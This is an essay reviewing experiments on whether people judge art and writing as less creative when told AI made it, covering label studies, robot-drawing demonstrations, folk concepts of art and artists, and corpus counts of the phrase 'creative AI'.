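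Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Will people embrace AI art?*, recruited 60 people through campus social media groups and had them rate 80 paintings from 1 to 9. AI had generated all 80, but the researchers labelled half as AI work and credited the rest to invented human painters. People rated the supposedly human paintings as more creative, more beautiful and more refined, and liked them better. Each painting had the same label for everyone, so the "human" half might have been better. To check, the researchers looked at ratings from another group who had seen no labels, and the two halves had almost the same average for creativity, 6.02 and 6.08.

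Zhang and colleagues report a standardised difference of 0.63 for creativity, but this seems to come from a formula for comparing two separate groups of people. The usual formula for cases where the same people rate both kinds of painting gives about 0.44. If the differences between people follow a bell curve, roughly two in three found the "human" paintings more creative on average.

Pooled results also show a modest bias against AI art. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combined experiments in which viewers learned that AI had made a picture. The effect was moderate for judgements about a picture's meaning and small for feelings such as liking. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the judgements about meaning included those of creativity and profundity, and that the bias was weaker among younger people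 and stronger in online studies than in laboratories or galleries. De Rooij also warned that many of the experiments presented AI as an artist working alone, whereas artists mostly use it as a material. The bias may therefore be smaller in an ordinary gallery.

The largest body of evidence on writing comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which reports 16 experiments that Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran with 27,491 people. People rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it. Michigan Ross, a business school, gives the average drop as 6.2 per cent, which would take a rating of 5 down to about 4.7.

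Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, went further and swapped the labels. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one dull story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 different styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of them. The researchers then asked 556 people, and 13 AI models, which of two passages better matched a given style, such as a sonnet or Cockney speech. The judges chose GPT-4's passage in these percentages of cases:

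| | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3 | 49.4 |
| True labels | 47.8 | 29.8 |
| Swapped labels | 61.5 | 64.1 |

Swapping the labels moved GPT-4's share among human judges by 13.7 percentage points. The two writers were close enough that this decided which one came out ahead.

However, the human label named Queneau, who had invented the exercises, so readers who didn't know what a "Noble" version should sound like had some reason to trust his version. Haverals and Martin found a similar shift with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested these only on the AI models.

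The models' bias was two and a half times as large as people's. They presumably learned it in training, from human writing or from people's ratings. This is a problem for researchers who use language models to score creative work, because a score may depend on whether the prompt identifies the author.

### Why the label lowers ratings

One explanation is that people think machines put in less effort. Zhang and colleagues told another 60 people about an imaginary program called SuperPainter, which had taken four years and 500 million yuan to develop and needed 30 to 40 minutes for each picture. People rated pictures attributed to SuperPainter as more creative than an ordinary AI's, though less creative than a human artist's. They also thought SuperPainter had put in more effort than the ordinary AI. But the description made SuperPainter sound more capable as well as slower, so people may have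 been responding to its ability. A better test would describe a slow program as no more capable than a fast one.

Other results are harder to defend as judgements about the work. In a third experiment, people chose between paintings attributed to a company's artists and paintings attributed to an AI. Half read that the company wanted the AI to help its artists, and half that it wanted the AI to replace them. The second group chose the AI's paintings as more creative much less often. A company's plan to replace its artists may be a good reason to object to the AI, but it doesn't affect how creative a painting is.

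In four experiments with 1,708 people, *Defending humankind* found that people saw the same artwork as less creative, and felt less awe, when they thought AI had made it. According to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023), the bias was stronger in people who believed that creativity is uniquely human. They may have been protecting a flattering idea of humanity. They may also have been applying their beliefs consistently, as someone who thinks only grapes can make wine would rate plum wine lower *as wine*.

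The label may also change how closely people look. In Zhang and colleagues' fourth experiment, people said they paid more attention to a painting's emotional expression when they thought a person had painted it, and this partly accounted for the higher ratings they gave those paintings. The researchers had planned to direct people's attention by instruction, but the instructions didn't work, so the finding comes from an analysis they added afterwards. If it holds up, some of the lower ratings are mistakes by anyone's standard, because a viewer who doesn't look for feeling in a picture may miss what is there.

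### Guessing the maker from the work

People also form beliefs about the maker when nobody tells them who or what it was. In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones a human had made. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of the 9,152 people who had named a favourite and also judged who made it. These people called their own favourite human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while others who looked at the same pictures called them human-made 54.6 per cent of the time. The pattern held for all 50 pictures, both human-made and AI-generated.

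Respondents who most disliked AI art still picked an AI picture as their favourite 47 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those who liked it most. In every group, between a third and two fifths of people picked a favourite that was made by AI but that they believed was made by a human.

These people named their favourite after making all their guesses, so they may have preferred pictures they thought people had made. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale made them 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a person wrote it. Some readers seem to reason that a poem that moves them must have been written by someone who meant it.

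This complicates the blind experiments, because people who aren't told who made a work can still guess, and their guesses may affect their ratings. And if people credit the machine work they love to humans, most of what they remember as machine work will be work they didn't like, so their low opinion of machine art will seem to come from experience.

### Watching a robot draw

A label gives people only one fact about how a work was made. *How Does Embodiment Affect the Human Perception of Computational Creativity?* (2022) proposed experiments that would reveal more of the process in stages, and Pennanen, Linkola and colleagues ran one in *From Product to Producer* (2025). They told 60 people that robots had autonomously drawn some still lifes. Each scene had an artificial plant, a toy animal and two artificial fruits.

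At the first stage, people saw only finished drawings. At the second, they also watched videos of drawings appearing line by line, filmed from under a transparent table so that the robot was out of sight. At the third, the researchers took away a folding screen and people watched the robots draw. After each drawing they rated the creativity of what they had observed from 0 to 100:

| What people saw | Average creativity |
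|---|---|
| The drawing | 48.3 |
| The drawing and how it appeared | 52.8 |
| The drawing, how it appeared and the robot | 58.5 |

One robot was a simple pen plotter and the other was a jointed arm that moved a little like a limb. The researchers expected the arm to seem more creative, but it scored about 2 points lower. That result is borderline, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time if the type of robot made no difference.

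Everyone went through the stages in the same order, because people who had seen the robot could no longer judge the drawing without knowing about it. Ratings might therefore have risen as people got used to the task. People were also rating "what you observe", which was a drawing at the first stage and a whole performance at the third, so someone could find the performance more creative without changing their mind about the drawing. Since no one watched a human artist, the experiment doesn't show whether seeing the process raises ratings more for robots than for people.

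At the end, the researchers revealed that a human artist had made all the drawings and that the robots had only copied the lines from a script. So people gave more credit for creativity when they saw more of the process, even though the robots had created nothing in it. They had watched a pen move, which looks much the same whether the lines are being decided on the spot or read from a file.

The result supports Colton and colleagues' view that audiences respond to how software works as well as to what it makes. It also shows how easily a convincing display can mislead them. Even if process matters to creativity, it doesn't follow that people can recognise the right process when they see it.

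### Art without an artist

The label experiments mostly measure how good or creative people think a work is. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art?*, Mikalonytė and Kneer (2022) asked instead which concepts people would apply to a machine and its work. In two experiments, they told 693 people about a painting, either abstract or representational, that a person or an AI-driven robot had made on purpose or by accident.

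According to a summary by UZH DSI, a research network at the University of Zurich to which Kneer belongs, people were about as willing to call the robot's painting art as the person's, but much less willing to call the robot an artist. This was partly because they were less inclined to think the robot had artistic intentions.

So people's judgment of a product doesn't settle their judgment of its producer, or vice versa. They can accept a work of art without an artist, which is probably how many of us think of driftwood on a mantelpiece. In a later study of 888 people, *The Folk Concept of Art*, Mikalonytė and Kneer (2023) found that people didn't require intentional creation for something to be art. But someone might call the driftwood art and still deny that anything creative had happened. It would be useful to repeat the experiments, asking some people whether the painting is creative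 and others whether the robot is.

The philosopher Caterina Moruzzi surveyed 161 people about creativity in July 2021. Most of them worked or studied at universities. They read short descriptions in which a person, an AI, two people, or a person with an AI painted a picture or developed a vaccine, and they rated how creative the process was on a seven-point scale. In some descriptions, the actor chose colours and stopped when the picture was as good as it could be, while in others the actor picked colours at random and stopped suddenly.

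Moruzzi (2022), in *Perceptions of Creativity in Artistic and Scientific Processes*, expected less resistance to creative machines in science than in art. Instead, people rated the AI 0.88 points below a single human in the story about a painting and 1.00 point below in the story about a vaccine. Across both stories, the gap was 0.98 points. But people also rated two humans working together 0.68 points below one working alone, and the difference between the AI and the human pair was small enough to be due to chance. Respondents may therefore have been favouring individuals working alone as well as humans.

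Some respondents would not judge how creative the painter was without seeing the painting. One wrote, "I'd need to see the result to tell how creative it is." Moruzzi (2022) reports in *The (Artificial) Physicality of Creativity* that whether the AI had a robotic body made no clear difference to people's judgments. This is some evidence against the idea that people deny creativity to software because it has no body.

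*Creative Agents* (Moruzzi, 2023) describes a positive correlation, for both human and artificial actors, between how much agency people saw in an actor and how creative they thought the process was. We would expect this if people accept the agency condition, which says that a creative act must be intentional. But Pearson and colleagues would expect the same correlation, because they treat intentions as evidence of a creative ability. A good general impression of an actor could also raise both ratings. To distinguish these explanations, a survey would need to ask whether people still call actors creative when they plainly have the ability but not the intention.

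Moruzzi cautions that her survey came before the boom in generative AI and might have different results now. A more recent Italian study, Micalizzi's *Ethics in Creative Production with a Focus on the (Italian) Public's Perceptions* (2026), suggests that the reluctance has lasted. It combined interviews and experiments with a survey of a representative sample of the population. Participants looked at pictures and listened to sound works by people and by AI. They often found the AI's work technically accomplished and aesthetically convincing but rarely considered it fully creative. Micalizzi connects this with the belief that creativity depends on intentions, emotions and lived experience.

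These Italians found the work very accomplished but did not call it creative. They might have thought it good but unoriginal, which would be enough to explain their judgment under the standard definition of "creative" as new and valuable. Otherwise, they seem to mean something more by the word.

### "Creative AI" in books and news

People's everyday word choices seem to suggest the opposite. Pearson and colleagues counted how often the phrases "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" occurred in Google's collection of digitised books from 1900 to 2022. Use of "creative AI" rose sharply from about 2017. They found a similar recent rise in a large collection of online newspapers and magazines from 2010 to 2022.

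Pearson and colleagues think the counts of the phrase "creative AI" support their view that authors and journalists are increasingly comfortable with calling AI creative. They acknowledge that the counts include neutral reports of the debate and sentences such as "there is no such thing as creative AI", and that even writers who use the phrase approvingly may not have thought hard about it.

The phrase is also ambiguous, which further weakens the evidence. A "creative department" is one that does creative work, and "creative software" is software for people who do such work. "Creative AI" can likewise name a type of product without claiming that the AI is creative, whereas "creative musician" almost always praises the musician. Pennanen and colleagues use "creative AI" throughout their paper but say in a footnote that they aren't concerned with whether AI can ever be truly creative. To find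 out what writers mean, someone would have to read a sample of the sentences and sort them into those that assert that AI is creative, those that deny it, and those that only name a type of product. The counts also stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so they miss the period in which most people first used these systems.

### Does the label mislead people or inform them?

On one reading of the label experiments, a prejudice against machines stops people from seeing that the painting is as creative as it was before they learned who made it. On the other reading, the label gives people relevant information. If creativity requires intentions or feelings, and people reasonably doubt that a machine has any, they should lower their rating when they learn that a machine made the painting. Similarly, we don't call people biased for thinking less of a poem after learning that its author copied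 it.

Some of the effect is clearly distortion. De Rooij found that labels slightly changed how people judged visual qualities such as colour, even though a painting's colours are the same whoever made it. The company that planned to replace its artists is another example, because both groups knew which paintings were supposed to be the AI's.

Prejudice may not explain all of the effect of knowing that the maker is a machine. In de Rooij's analysis, the effect was larger on judgements of meaning, which include creativity, than on judgements of visual qualities such as colour. This could be because knowing the maker is a machine gives people information that bears on creativity but not on colour. It could also be because creativity is vaguer than colour, and so easier for prejudice to influence.

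In their last experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate proposed uses for new materials, such as preserving flowers in clear resin, and found no significant difference between uses labelled as human and as AI. The evidence that the label made no difference was fairly good for usefulness but weak for novelty. People may be fairer to machines in science than in art, though Moruzzi's vaccine story suggests otherwise. But Zhang and colleagues had also changed the question, from how creative the paintings were to how novel and how useful the ideas were. Perhaps the label affects how creative people judge something to be, but not how they rate its novelty and usefulness, the two ingredients of the standard definition. Asking all three questions about the same ideas would test this.

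An experiment that separated the two readings would have to give people the facts they would otherwise guess from the label. Suppose everyone reads the same poem with the same detailed record of how it was written, including the drafts, the reasons for each change and the poems its author had learned from. Half are told the author is a person and half are told it is a machine. They all rate the poem's creativity and something that can't depend on the author, such as how regular its metre is.

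If the two groups now agree about creativity, people had been using the label to guess roughly how the poem was made. They cared about the process and would give full credit to a machine that made the poem in the right way. If the machine's poem gets about equally lower marks for metre and creativity, prejudice is the better explanation. If it loses marks only for creativity, people probably think that creativity requires something the record leaves out, such as feeling. The researchers could test that by adding a poem a person composed while sleepwalking. If that poem scored as low as the machine's, people would be objecting to the missing experience and not to the machine.

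Moruzzi's survey loosely resembles this experiment, because she described people and AIs in similar terms and the AIs still scored lower. But the descriptions were only a few lines about choosing colours, so readers may have imagined a richer process for the person. Readers also rated only agency, creativity and authorship, so the survey has no ratings of anything like metre to compare.

Even the ideal experiment would show only what people require of a creator, and they could be wrong about whether machines have it. The people who watched the robots were wrong about how the drawings came about, and they would still have been wrong if they had all agreed. If creativity requires consciousness, whether a machine is creative depends on whether it is conscious, which we can't find out by surveying people.

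Usage matters to arguments that are based on usage. Paul and Stokes defend the agency condition partly by claiming that certain statements would sound like nonsense, and that argument gets weaker if competent speakers keep making those statements and find them sensible. But the word "creative" may also be changing its meaning. In 1900 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. People now use the word almost entirely for machines, but not because they discovered that machines fit the old meaning. If everyone comes to call AI creative, they may have recognised that it meets the old standard, or they may have started using a new one, and we can't tell which by counting how often they say it.
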